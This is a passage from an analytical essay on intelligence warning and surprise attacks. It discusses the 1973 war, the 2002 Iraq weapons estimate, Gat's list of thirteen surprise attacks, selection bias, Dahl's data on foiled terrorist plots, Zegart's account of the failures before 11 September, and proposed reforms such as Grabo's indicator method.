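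The alert also had benefits. During it, the army moved a reserve armoured brigade to a camp nearer the front. In early October, although military intelligence still thought the Arab states did not intend war, the army sent another brigade to the Golan Heights, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits these two moves with saving the Golan. The October move follows the rule for acting. Intelligence officers thought war unlikely, but the possible loss was very large because the Golan had little room for retreat and civilians lived close by. Moving one brigade also cost much less than calling up the reserves, who make up most of Israel's army.

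The May alarm might not have been false if the alert itself led Egypt to hold back. The National Research Council's *Learning and Evaluation* (2011) lists self-defeating predictions among the reasons intelligence services struggle to learn from experience.

General Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, later used an example of two parrots to explain why warning is difficult. Every day a red parrot predicts war and a blue parrot predicts no war. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days, and Zeira asked which one you would believe. He gave the example in an interview that Gat cites from a book by Aviram Barkai.

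McClelland rejects the percentage of correct forecasts as a measure because it depends so heavily on how rare the event is. In the worked example, the blue parrot would be right in 99.8 per cent of weeks, while the system that catches nine attacks in ten would be right in only 95 per cent. But neither parrot gives its owner any information, because each makes the same forecast whether or not war is coming. The red parrot has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent, and the blue parrot has 0 per cent for both, so both have zero discriminability.

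Zeira's story explains well why people come to trust an officer who always reassures them, but it does not show that they are right to do so. Elazar was not a red parrot, since he did not predict war every day. His colleagues needed to know whether he was more likely to raise the alarm when Egypt was preparing to attack than when it was not, and they could not learn that from a single alarm in May.

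### The 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

In 2002 American intelligence agencies raised a false alarm when they judged that Iraq had active programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found that it had none. McClelland suggests that missing the attacks of 11 September had lowered the agencies' threshold for judging something a threat. He compares this with two incidents in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate *Stark* did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

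Experiments support the general idea, since people do move their thresholds when the consequences of the two errors change. But a lower threshold after September 2001 cannot explain most of the Iraq error. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, points out that other countries' intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, apparently also believed that the Iraqi programmes existed. One of the main mistakes also began before the attacks, in the spring of 2001, when American analysts started to argue that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium.

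Iraq was buying the tubes secretly through intermediaries, and most of the agencies took the secrecy as a sign of a nuclear programme. But the United Nations had also forbidden Iraq to import such tubes for ordinary weapons, so Iraq would have hidden the purchases in either case. The secrecy was therefore about equally likely under both explanations and should hardly have changed the analysts' estimate. Jervis found that analysts made the same mistake when they took tanker trucks at suspected sites as a sign of chemical weapons, since Iraq could also have used the trucks for safety around conventional munitions.

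Analysts also gave too little weight to the absence of evidence. In 2002 the CIA asked its officers around the world to look for information on Iraqi weapons programmes, but this larger effort produced little. Iraqi scientists whom the agencies contacted reported no programmes, and the agencies found no sign that Iraq was seeking centrifuge parts other than the tubes. Jervis compares this with British intelligence in the Second World War, which worded its questions about a suspected German weapon neutrally so that agents would not just report what London expected.

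Even so, Jervis concluded that better analysis would have made the judgements "less certain" without reversing them. He thought the most reasonable estimate was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. Saddam Hussein had used poison gas against Iran, had sought other such weapons before 1991, and was refusing to cooperate fully with inspectors, even though his refusal made an American invasion almost certain. Given that record, analysts needed strong evidence to conclude that he had stopped.

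Jervis's argument depends on how informative the missing evidence was, as some invented figures show. Suppose an analyst starts with 90 per cent confidence that the programmes exist, which is odds of nine to one. If evidence is twice as likely to be missing when there are no programmes as when there are, her confidence falls to 82 per cent. If it is five times as likely, her confidence falls to 64 per cent. Only above nine times would she think the programmes probably did not exist. Jervis's conclusion is therefore sound if the missing evidence was only moderately informative. That is plausible, because Iraq could have hidden a programme from most of its scientists, but Jervis did not measure how informative the missing evidence was.

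A drop from 90 to 64 per cent can still matter to a leader who follows the rule for acting. It would hardly affect the case for more inspections, which do little harm, but it could decide whether a war was justified, because a war does so much harm. Jervis doubted that the drop would have mattered in practice in 2002, because he thought the American government would have gone to war on any honest reading of the evidence.

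Jervis also considered how much of the error was bad luck. The estimate of biological weapons relied heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whose reports of mobile laboratories were false. A single CIA analyst strongly influenced the view that the tubes were for enriching uranium. Jervis thought that without these two people the agencies would probably still have suspected Iraq, but their estimate would have been much less alarming. He added that a good system should cope with one bad source and one mistaken analyst. Checking sources more thoroughly could have reduced the error without making analysts slower to warn of real programmes.

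### Which reforms can reduce both errors

Worst-case analysis and penalties for missed attacks only lower the threshold for warning, and penalties for false alarms only raise it. McClelland thinks American terrorism analysts may have learned to warn too readily, while weapons analysts may have learned from Iraq to hold back. Moving the threshold can still be worthwhile if the old one did not suit the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms. But a government that lowers it after a missed attack should expect more false alarms.

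Asking analysts to be more imaginative has limited value. Analysts who always look for unusual explanations will catch more exceptions, but Jervis points out that they will also be wrong in many normal cases. To reduce both kinds of error, they would need a way to tell in advance which cases are exceptional.

Assigning someone to argue for an alternative does not guarantee this either. Jervis's earlier article, *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), mentions that Israeli intelligence had a team challenge its view of Iraqi weapons but found the team's arguments unpersuasive. Even a fair hearing for the correct view may not change analysts' conclusion if the available evidence favours a wrong one.

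Better sources and better checks on existing sources can reduce both errors. Analysts can also get better at telling real threats from harmless activity without collecting anything new, by asking how likely each report would be if the explanation were harmless and what they would expect to see if the threat were real. These habits would have helped with the aluminum tubes and the missing evidence in Iraq. They are more useful than general advice to avoid bias because they tell an analyst what to do with a particular report.

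Agencies that share information can catch many more attacks without raising more false alarms. In the model above, suppose two agencies hold independent evidence, and each alone would catch 66 per cent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. By combining their evidence, they would catch 90 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. The gain disappears if both agencies rely on the same informant, and it shrinks if analysts who work together stop questioning one another, as Betts feared. Agencies can avoid some of this loss by pooling their reports but keeping separate teams to interpret them.

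Other reforms reduce the harm errors cause without making them rarer. If leaders have responses ready that require few resources, such as the modest changes in alert levels that Wirtz recommends, they can act on weaker evidence. They can also design policies that will not fail disastrously if the intelligence behind them is wrong. Jervis calls this idea cogent but politically unacceptable.

If an intelligence service only changes its threshold for issuing warnings, it can reduce missed attacks only by increasing false alarms, and vice versa. Better evidence or reasoning can reduce either error without increasing the other, but it is hard to know how much such improvements achieve in practice without a record of hits and false alarms. The National Academies noted in 2011 that American intelligence had made limited use of signal detection and similar methods. When McClelland searched several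 years of unclassified national estimates, he found few of the probability words that the agencies had officially defined and many uses of "could". Nobody can score a forecast that something could happen, because it is compatible with any outcome.

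## Whether surprise attacks always succeed

Nobody has counted the correct warnings and false alarms for wars, but historians can list the surprise attacks. Gat, who teaches national security at Tel Aviv University, looked for every attempt in the twentieth century to open a war by surprise. He chose that century because that was when mechanised forces first made a stunning opening blow possible. He found 13 attempts, and all succeeded. Surprise attacks launched once a war is under way have a more mixed record.

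### Thirteen attacks

The earliest case is Japan's attack on Russia in 1904. In 1941 Germany surprised the Soviet Union and Japan surprised the United States. In 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and China then entered the war against the United Nations forces. Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 and 1967, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. The other cases are China's attack on India in 1962, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, Iraq's invasions of Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982.

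Gat counts a surprise attack as a success if it caught the other side unprepared and did it severe harm, at least in the short term. The attacker could still lose later, as Germany and Japan lost the wars they began in 1941 and Argentina lost the Falklands within three months of seizing them.

A surprise attack can succeed even when people on the victim's side saw it coming. Grabo maintained that American analysts had forecast both attacks in Korea. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, notes that China had explicitly said it would intervene if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas. In 1973 Ashraf Marwan, who was close to the Egyptian president and secretly helping Israel, warned Israel the night before the war, and it began to mobilise. Gat's list therefore records how ready the victims were, which depends on leaders and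 commanders as well as analysts.

Because every victim was surprised, Gat sees no difference in outcomes that could be explained by the faults scholars often blame, such as analysts' biases, closed minds or groupthink (the pressure within a group to agree). He later added that no country's intelligence structure, methods or reforms had changed the result either.

Thirteen cases are too few to show that surprise attacks always succeed. If each attack had a 90 per cent chance of achieving surprise, and the outcomes were independent, all 13 would still succeed about one time in four. Good analysis might therefore prevent one surprise in ten, even though every attack on the list succeeded.

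The list may also be incomplete. It includes two attacks from 1941 that widened an existing war, but not Germany's invasion of Norway in April 1940, which did the same and took the Norwegians by surprise. Including Norway would add another success, but its omission makes it harder to be sure that no failed attempts were left out.

### How visible preparations mislead

Aircraft can attack with little visible preparation, and ships with not much more, but an army preparing to invade has to gather troops, equipment, supplies and ammunition near the border. Gat finds that in almost all of his cases the victim could see these forces but misjudged what they were for.

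Some victims of surprise attacks thought the enemy was bluffing. Stalin saw the German build-up of 1941 partly as pressure in a quarrel over eastern Europe, especially Romania and its oil. In 1990 the United States, Kuwait and Israeli military intelligence believed Iraq was posturing to win a disputed oil field. A few days before Iraq invaded, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that the United States did not necessarily support Kuwait's position in that dispute. Analysts may also think a threat is meant for the enemy's own public, as they did when President Sadat of Egypt repeatedly threatened war after 1971.

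Others thought the enemy was afraid. After the Israeli air force shot down 12 Syrian warplanes on 13 September 1973, Israeli military intelligence attributed the Syrian buildup near the Golan Heights to fear of another Israeli attack. Stalin made a similar mistake about the Germans. He forbade patrols across the border and increased shipments of raw materials to Germany to avoid provoking an attack that Hitler had already decided on.

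An attacker can also disguise its preparations as an exercise. The Soviet Union did this before it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Israeli intelligence knew of that precedent, but in 1973 it still mistook the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise, because Egypt had held such exercises there for years.

These explanations mislead analysts because each predicts the same tanks in the same places. A bluff works only if it looks like a real preparation, so a competent bluffer does most of what an attacker would do. More photographs of the tanks will therefore hardly change an analyst's estimate. She needs evidence that a bluffer would have no reason to produce, such as expensive preparations that the enemy tries to hide, or a report from someone who knows what the enemy has decided. Gat thinks the Americans may have had such a source before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. He treats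 that case as an exception because the Americans announced the date of the invasion in advance.

The same reasoning helps explain why surprise is less reliable once a war has begun. By then, few people think the enemy's forces are only for show, even if they look much as they did before.

Deception works best when it supports what the victim already believes. Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel who spent more than 25 years in Israeli military intelligence, makes this point for the Modern War Institute about the German deception of 1941 and the Egyptian one of 1973. He thinks Israel probably deceived Iran in the same way before striking it in June 2025.

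### Attacks that look too risky to try

An attack can become safer because it looks reckless, which is known as Handel's risk paradox. Handel, who taught at the US Naval War College, wrote in 1977 that the greater the risk, "the less likely it seems and the less risky it becomes". The defender sees that the attack would fail against an alert army and concludes that no sensible enemy would try it. He therefore does not put the army on alert, so the attack can succeed.

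A reckless attack can be the better choice because the defender is less likely to expect it. In a hypothetical case, an ordinary attack has a 50 per cent chance of success against an alert defender and a 90 per cent chance against an unprepared one. The defender is alert to ordinary attacks 80 per cent of the time, so they succeed 58 per cent of the time. A reckless attack has only a 5 per cent chance against an alert defender and an 80 per cent chance against an unprepared one. But because it seems absurd, the defender is alert to it only 10 per cent of the time, so it succeeds about 73 per cent of the time.

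The audacious attack loses this advantage if the chance that the defender is alert rises from 10 per cent to about 30 per cent. The defender would still be unprepared most of the time, but the attacker would do better with the ordinary plan. A warning system can therefore make an audacious attack unattractive even if it isn't very reliable, provided the attacker knows roughly how good the system is.

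Wirtz has built a theory of surprise from Handel's writings. He sets out five propositions in Military Strategy Magazine:

1. Surprise temporarily removes the opponent. War is normally a duel, but an attacker who meets no resistance can carry out a plan almost as an administrative task. Two five-man teams with box-cutters could destroy the World Trade Center because nobody opposed them.
2. This attracts the weaker side in a conflict, because it cannot achieve the same aims by fighting.
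3. The stronger side dismisses warnings of the attack as far-fetched, as Handel's paradox predicts.
4. The stronger side expects any war to be a contest of strength. It asks how the enemy's plan would fare against its own forces on alert, as Israeli officers did with a Hamas plan they obtained before October 2023.
5. Surprise wears off, the contest of strength begins, and the weaker side usually suffers for having started it.

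The theory explains how both sides can judge the balance of forces correctly and still act so differently. The weaker side is thinking about the first hours of the attack, while the stronger side is thinking about the war that would follow. The theory fits Japan in 1941 and Egypt and Syria in 1973 quite well, but fits other cases on Gat's list badly. The Soviet Union was far stronger than Czechoslovakia, and Iraq was far stronger than Kuwait, so the victims had no reason to think an invasion was beyond the enemy's means. The confusion between a real attack and a bluff or an exercise explains those surprises better.

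Handel expected a theory of surprise to be better at explaining disasters than at preventing them. A defender who has learned of the paradox knows that some absurd-looking plans are real, but not which ones, and he cannot prepare for them all.

### Attacks that never took place

One objection Gat considers is that there may have been failed attempts at surprise that nobody knows about. He replies that historians know the wars of the twentieth century very well and should not assume that unknown failures exist. This is convincing for attacks that took place, since an army that ran into a prepared defence on the first day of a war would have left plenty of evidence. It is less convincing for attacks that a government planned in secret and then dropped.

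The other objection is that an attacker who finds the victim prepared can wait for a better moment. Gat accepts this possibility but finds it astonishing that every attack that went ahead succeeded.

The success of surprise attacks is less astonishing if attackers strike only when they expect to succeed. Suppose that enemies prepare ten surprise attacks over a century, and the victims' intelligence services warn of six. The victims call up their reserves, and the enemies notice and cancel those six attacks. They carry out the other four, which all succeed. A historian who counts only the attacks that took place will find that surprise never fails, even though warning prevented most of the planned attacks.

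This is selection bias, which arises when the way cases are selected is related to the result being measured. Gat's list usually includes an attack only if the enemy still expected to achieve surprise, so the success rate of these attacks is weak evidence of how often warning works. The list also cannot show that reforms have had no effect, because a reform that led an enemy to cancel an attack would have removed that attack from the list.

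Gat's reply is still partly convincing. We might expect attackers to misjudge their victims now and then, but none of them did, which suggests that an attacker can usually tell whether the other side is ready. This is plausible, because a country can hardly hide that it is calling up its reserves, while only a few people may know of an enemy's decision to attack. The attacker also chooses the date, so the defender has to be ready at all times.

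Gat's 13 cases therefore best support the conclusion that an enemy who decides to strike, and can choose the moment, will nearly always find its victim unprepared. They do not show how often warning has stopped an enemy from striking at all.

Shlaim's point that a correct warning can look like a false alarm applies to all six cancelled attacks in the example above. The intelligence services appear to have given six false alarms and missed all four attacks that went ahead. A government that judged its analysts by this record would think them useless and might punish them for the six correct warnings.

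An intelligence service cannot simply count its false alarms as successes, because an analyst who warned of war every month could then claim each time to have prevented it. Researchers need evidence from the other side to tell a cancelled attack from a false alarm. Orders, minutes or officers' testimony would have to show that the enemy had decided to attack and changed its mind because it had lost surprise. Such evidence often appears only decades later, if at all. Nobody knows how many cancelled attacks are missing from the record, so selection bias weakens Gat's inference but does not prove that warning usually works.

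Shlaim took a middle position. He examined reforms that might make failures less frequent but did not suggest that any reform could eliminate surprise.

### Barnea's counterexamples

Barnea objects that Gat's picture is one-dimensional, and gives three cases of successful intelligence warnings. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told Israeli leaders a year in advance that the Shah of Iran was likely to fall, and Israel used the time to stockpile oil. His fall surprised the United States. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, warned in the 1980s of a plan by Jewish extremists to destroy the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, which could have started a wider conflict. The third case is the American and British warning to Ukraine in 2022.

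These cases show that strategic warning can be accurate and useful. The oil reserves are an especially good example, because Israel benefited from the warning even though it couldn't prevent the revolution. But in none of the three cases did a surprise attack meant to open a war fail because the victim was ready. A revolution has no commander who can hide its date, and a small group of conspirators at home is much easier to stop than a foreign army. By Barnea's own account, Ukraine's leader disregarded the warning. The examples refute the claim that intelligence never gives useful warning, but not Gat's narrower claim about the opening of wars.

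In his reply at the end of Barnea's paper, Gat complains that Barnea seems to think a different definition of strategic surprise would change the finding. Gat does not consider surprise nearly inevitable, because an intelligence service that fails to predict a war may still report enough about the enemy's forces to limit the damage. This position is much milder than his list of surprise attacks that all succeeded might suggest, and it is close to Barnea's.

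### Plots that failed

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl (2013), a former US naval intelligence officer, compares intelligence failures with successes. He compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, and the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa with a New York plot that the authorities stopped in 1993. He also examines the attacks of 11 September 2001 and nine well-known military surprises, from the Korean War to the invasion of Kuwait.

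Dahl concludes that warning prevents an attack when the intelligence is precise enough to act on and the people who receive it are willing to listen. At Midway, the US Navy had specific information about Japanese plans, and its commanders had become more receptive after Pearl Harbor. Both conditions were missing in 1941. Dahl argues that the Americans had never collected the specific intelligence they needed, whereas Wohlstetter thought that the signals were present but concealed by noise.

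In February 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in New York. A few months later, another group planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters, a federal building and two road tunnels. The FBI had an informant in the group, and agents arrested the men while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl points out that no one had reorganised the agencies between the bombing and the arrests. The bombing had made the police look for similar groups and made senior officials listen to what they found. The case shows that an agency can succeed without being reorganised, though a reorganisation might still have helped.

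Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, lists a larger set of 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against Americans from 1987 to October 2010, excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted an attack as unsuccessful if the plotters never carried it out, or if it killed none of its targets and caused no significant destruction. The plotters tried and failed in 15 cases and gave up in nine. The authorities or others outside the plot stopped 128, and Dahl could not establish why the remaining 24 failed.

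He then looked at how the authorities learned of the 128 plots that they or others had stopped. A plot can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What helped to stop the plot | Planned or aimed at the US (89 plots) | Overseas (39 plots) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| A chance encounter with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
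| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats or announcements by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

Human sources helped stop about three-quarters of the domestic plots. In January 2006, for example, a group of men took a video to an electronics shop in New Jersey to be copied onto a disc. An employee saw that the video showed them firing what looked like automatic rifles, hesitated for a day and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. Agents arrested the men in May 2007, when they tried to buy machine guns for an attack on the Fort Dix army base. The informants could report what the men were planning, so nobody had to piece the plot together from scattered clues.

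Dahl infers that agencies stop most plots by collecting precise new information. He therefore rejects, for most plots, the usual diagnosis that agencies already have the information and fail to put it together. If he is right, better collection would prevent more attacks than better analysis or reorganising the agencies.

He acknowledges that his data cannot establish this on their own. They cover only unsuccessful plots, so we cannot tell from them whether informants were less common in plots that succeeded. If police had an informant in three-quarters of those as well, informants would make no difference. A later project by START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, allows this comparison. START (2017) separates successful plots from those that failed through the plotters' own actions and those that someone else foiled. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist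 Plots in the United States* has a stated scope of 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017.

The number of thwarted plots also overstates the number of attacks that the authorities prevented. Six men from Lackawanna, New York, trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001, but they were not planning any attack when the FBI arrested them the next year. In several other cases, plotters tried to carry out attacks with fake weapons or explosives that law enforcement officials had supplied, and some of these plotters might never have obtained real ones.

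Two reviews of the book, both titled *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, find other weaknesses. Air University Press' review considers the nine military cases too brief and too focused on American analysts. For the 1973 war, Dahl examines why the Americans did not foresee the attack but not how receptive Israeli leaders were. Burkett (2017), a CIA historian, objects that when leaders refuse to believe a warning, Dahl still blames the intelligence service, reasoning that the warning must have been unclear or too general. This could make the theory circular, much like Wirtz's emphasis on receptive leaders. If a warning counts as precise only when leaders act on it, precise warnings will always appear to work.

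Despite these faults, Dahl's data show how much Gat's result depends on counting only attacks that the enemy launched. If Dahl had counted that way, he would have dropped the 128 plots that the authorities or others stopped and the nine that the plotters abandoned, and American counterterrorism would have looked far less successful.

Intelligence successes against terrorists are also easier to count than successes against armies. Planning a terrorist attack is a crime, so the police can arrest the plotters, and the trial creates a public record of the warning that worked. A government that learns of an invasion plan can only prepare, and if the enemy then does not attack, there may be nothing to show that the warning was right. American officials complain, however, that most successes against terrorists stay secret too.

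### Preparing for an attack without warning

A government cannot rely on being warned, whatever the true success rate of surprise attacks. After such an attack, critics often demand that the army base its deployments on what the enemy can do rather than on guesses about what it intends, and they may also want the army on high alert at all times. Gat thinks both demands are largely impractical if taken literally, because Israel faces threats from several directions and cannot keep its reservists mobilised for long. He recommends that a government ask what would happen if a dangerous enemy attacked without any precise warning, and always keep enough forces in place to prevent a total collapse.

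This is a form of hedging, and Gat's main example is the reinforcement of the Golan Heights in October 1973 from 77 tanks to 177. The analysts had misjudged Syria's intentions, but their accurate reports of its massive deployment prompted the reinforcement. Gat believes that Syria would have taken the Golan had it not been for the extra tanks, Marwan's warning and the mobilisation that followed. Nobody can check that judgement directly, but it is reasonable to think that an extra hundred tanks mattered a great deal. They did not deter Syria from attacking.

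Barnea thinks that Gat's approach would require a much larger standing army, which would hurt economic growth and civilian welfare. He would rather have analysts chart each threat by its probability and by the harm that would follow if they misjudged that probability. An unlikely attack that would do great harm would then call for some response, such as an alert at dawn and a few more troops. Gat answers that he never proposed a constant high alert, only a minimum level of readiness. Both want the possible harm to count even when an attack seems unlikely. But Barnea's response depends on some sign that makes analysts consider a particular threat, while Gat's minimum has to be in place before any sign appears.

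The minimum still depends on intelligence, because a government has to know roughly what the enemy can do. Before October 2023 Israel misread Hamas's intentions and also underestimated its capabilities, so even a defence that matched its estimate would have been too weak. Israel had a better idea of what Hezbollah's raiding force could do from Lebanon, but Gat thinks Israel's deployment on that border was also far below the minimum. The army there was counting on military intelligence to warn it in time.

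## The case that organisational reform can reduce failure

Reformers think bad organisation is a major reason why intelligence services fail to give warning. They want warning to come more often, whereas Gat wants a defence that holds when none comes. The most detailed version of the reformers' argument concerns the United States before 11 September 2001. Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) draws on interviews with 75 current and former officials and concludes that the CIA and the FBI failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War.

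### Twenty-three missed opportunities

In January 2000 the CIA watched a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. It learned the full name of one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and that he had a US visa. Three of the men then took a two-hour flight to Bangkok and disappeared before the CIA's urgent messages arrived there. The agency did not look for them again for a year and a half. It put al-Mihdhar on the State Department's watch list only on 23 August 2001, when he was already in the United States, nineteen days before he helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

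Zegart blames the CIA's organisation more than its individual officers. Each field office covered its own territory, so one office watched the men in Malaysia, another was responsible for Thailand, and nobody managed the handover. Officers had no formal training in putting terrorists on the watch list, because this had hardly mattered in the Cold War. They also relied on the CIA's own files, although the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have given them the full name of a second man, Nawaf al-Hazmi, and the State Department's records would have shown that he too had a visa.

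By Zegart's count, the CIA missed eleven opportunities to disrupt the plot and the FBI missed twelve. CIA officers lost the men in Bangkok, failed three times to put them on the watch list, failed four times to tell the FBI what they knew, and failed three times to connect new reports with old ones. An FBI agent in Phoenix suggested in a July 2001 memo that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, might be training terrorists in American flight schools. The memo never reached the FBI's leaders or any other intelligence agency.

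Some of these opportunities look very good. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory, and both men had met an FBI informant there many times. The informant's FBI handler later told Congress that his office would have given them "the full court press" if it had known what the CIA knew. Zegart acknowledges that he was speculating with knowledge of the attacks.

How much the number of missed opportunities matters also depends on whether their chances of success were independent. Suppose each of the 23 had a 5 per cent chance of stopping the plot. If these chances were independent, agencies that took every opportunity would have had a 69 per cent chance of stopping it. But many of the opportunities concerned the same two men, and an FBI office that could not find them in 2000 might not have found them in 2001 either. If all 23 would have succeeded or failed together, the overall chance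 would have been 5 per cent.

### Recommendations that agencies ignored

A list of missed opportunities is open to the objection that its author knows in hindsight which leads mattered. Zegart therefore also examined what reformers proposed before the attacks. She found 12 unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001, by official commissions, government bodies and think tanks, with 340 recommendations about intelligence. The government took no action on 268 of them, or 79 per cent. It fully carried out 35, partly carried out 30, and carried out seven to an unknown extent.

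In *9/11*, a reply to critics on a law blog, Zegart (2007) emphasised that 84 per cent of the recommendations dealt with four weaknesses: poor information sharing (including related personnel problems), agencies that did not work as a team, unclear priorities and too little intelligence from human sources. The official inquiries into the attacks later blamed the same four weaknesses.

This is good evidence that people could see the faults beforehand, but weaker evidence that correcting them would have stopped the attacks. The total counts a proposal again each time another study makes it, and counts minor changes the same as major ones. The studies also disagreed on some points. For example, nine recommended more effort on human sources and one recommended less. An inquiry could recommend better information sharing after almost any intelligence failure, so it is not very surprising that the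 earlier and later diagnoses match.

The government carried out 35 of the recommendations, but Zegart says that most of these only called for further study of a problem, so they provide little evidence of whether reform worked.

### Why the agencies did not adapt

Zegart argues that reform failed partly because people in organisations become attached to their routines. Some FBI agents, for example, still kept case files in shoeboxes. Politicians and officials also have little to gain from reform. A president who takes on the intelligence agencies uses up political capital that he could use elsewhere, and each agency wants to protect its independence. In the late 1990s George Tenet, who ran the CIA as director of central intelligence, ordered that officers serve in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks. Every agency, including the CIA, ignored the order.

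The third reason is how the American government divides power. Tenet was supposed to coordinate all the intelligence agencies, but he controlled less than a fifth of their combined budget, and the secretary of defense controlled the rest. Bills in 1992 and 1996 to change this had to get past the armed services committees of Congress, whose members sided with the Defense Department.

Zegart thinks that better organisation would have helped, but that these obstacles to it are permanent. Robert Mueller, who became director of the FBI a week before the attacks, had strong support from the White House and Congress, yet in 2005 he had to tell Congress that a new electronic filing system had cost $170 million and did not work. Zegart's evidence supports Betts's pessimism about whether agencies can carry out reforms, but challenges his doubts about whether those reforms would help.

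An article in Responsible Statecraft (2021) disputes the idea that agencies change only under outside pressure. The CIA brought officers from different departments together in a counterterrorism centre on its own initiative, and later set up a special unit on bin Laden. In early 2001 the intelligence agencies told Congress that his group was the most serious threat to the country. The article calls their work a strategic success and a tactical failure.

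Much of Zegart's evidence is compatible with this. The CIA created a unit that recognised the danger, but only five analysts were assigned to bin Laden on the day of the attacks, and only 6 per cent of FBI staff worked on counterterrorism. The agencies had changed their assessment of the threat much faster than they changed how they used people and money.

Zegart also challenges the view that leaders' attention decides whether warning works. In December 1999 President Clinton's senior officials met daily because they expected terrorist attacks around the new year, and some later credited these meetings with preventing attacks. But the main breakthrough came when a customs inspector, Diana Dean, noticed a fidgety driver leaving a ferry from Canada. His car contained explosives for an attack on Los Angeles airport. Dean's agency was not on heightened alert, and she credited her training and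 experience for noticing him.

The case shows that a government can improve its chances of stopping an attack by training people far below the president. But luck clearly played a part, and one arrest is not enough to establish that training matters more than leadership. Senior officials' attention may have helped the agencies follow up the leads the arrest produced to suspected terrorists in Montreal, Boston and New York.

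### Grabo's indicator method

Cynthia Grabo's method of using indicators requires changes in how analysts work, but a service can adopt it without merging agencies or waiting for a new law. The method has six main steps:

1. Analysts choose a hostile act to watch for, such as an invasion, and work out what the adversary would have to do beforehand.
2. They turn these preparations into a list of indicators. They draw on the general history of war, on the adversary's military doctrine and on its behaviour in recent crises.
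3. They establish what is normal, so that they can recognise a change. An army that holds an exercise every autumn will move troops every autumn.
4. They ask the people who collect intelligence to look for the indicators, and note which ones nobody is able to observe.
5. They keep a running chronology of relevant reports, including odd ones that they cannot yet explain.
6. They judge the pattern as a whole and tell policymakers how likely the hostile act is.

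Grabo distinguished an indicator, which is a step the adversary might take, from an indication, which is evidence that it is taking that step. The distinction helps analysts avoid the common mistake of assuming that an enemy is not doing something because they have no evidence of it. If they have no indication that an enemy is moving ammunition, the enemy may not be moving any, or nobody may be in a position to see it.

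The final judgement has to take account of how strongly each indicator points to an attack and whether the indicators are independent, as well as how many have appeared. In an invented example, an analyst sees an army on exercise and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that it is about to attack. She then sees three indicators, each twice as likely before an attack as during an exercise. If they are independent, her estimate rises to 14 per cent. If a single exercise order would produce all three, they add little more evidence than one would, and her estimate rises only to about 4 per cent. A single indicator that is 25 times as likely before an attack as during an exercise would raise her estimate from 2 to 34 per cent.

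Shortly before the October 1973 war, for example, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an Egyptian military exercise would not have required.

The method improves discriminability if it leads analysts to collect and weigh this kind of evidence. It may also slow the loss of knowledge when experienced analysts leave, since their successors inherit the list and the chronology. Its main weakness is that the list reflects the attack analysts have imagined. A list designed for a Soviet invasion would not have helped anyone notice the September 11 hijackers taking flying lessons.

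### Davis's middle position

In his CIA paper, Davis argued that intelligence services can reduce tactical surprise but cannot eliminate it, because no service can penetrate every plot. Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, as defenders do, and even a small change in method or a simple deception can make surprise more likely. Strategic warning can limit the damage when surprise occurs. It can also improve tactical warning by leading a government to fund more collection against a particular enemy.

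Davis thought the CIA was wrong to shift away from strategic analysis. Cuts in the 1990s seemed to have reduced strategic analysis more sharply than tactical analysis, and after September 2001 the agencies moved many more analysts to tactical work. He wanted more people for strategic warning, but preferred to put them in the existing analytic units instead of creating another layer of organisation. They would concentrate on the threats that could do the most damage, even if these were not the most likely.

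His most important proposal was to involve the officials who would have to act on a warning. They would help choose which threats analysts studied and share ownership of the lists of indicators with them. In one hypothetical case, analysts assume that a friendly government is safe because its security forces are loyal. They could test this assumption by tracking church sermons, informal newsletters and the price of rice, which might show growing anger among the public and junior officers. An official who had already agreed that these signs mattered would find them harder to dismiss.

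Betts and Wirtz both emphasise that leaders do not respond to correct warnings, and Davis's proposal would address this problem. His model was Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, where policy officials and intelligence officers produce assessments together, though he admitted that his picture of it might be "romanticized". However, officials may push analysts towards the conclusions that the officials want. Davis replied that leaders should not tolerate such abuses, but this is a weak safeguard because some of the pressure would come from the leaders themselves.

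Davis could point to cases where warning had worked. In the early 1990s, American intelligence helped the government defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan. Officials acted on the evidence even though it was not conclusive. Davis accepts that some failures are inevitable, but he expects reform to prevent others and reduce the harm from the rest.

### The American reform of 2004

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September published its recommendations in the summer of 2004. In December, Congress turned most of them into law as the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act addressed several of the weaknesses in Zegart's list:

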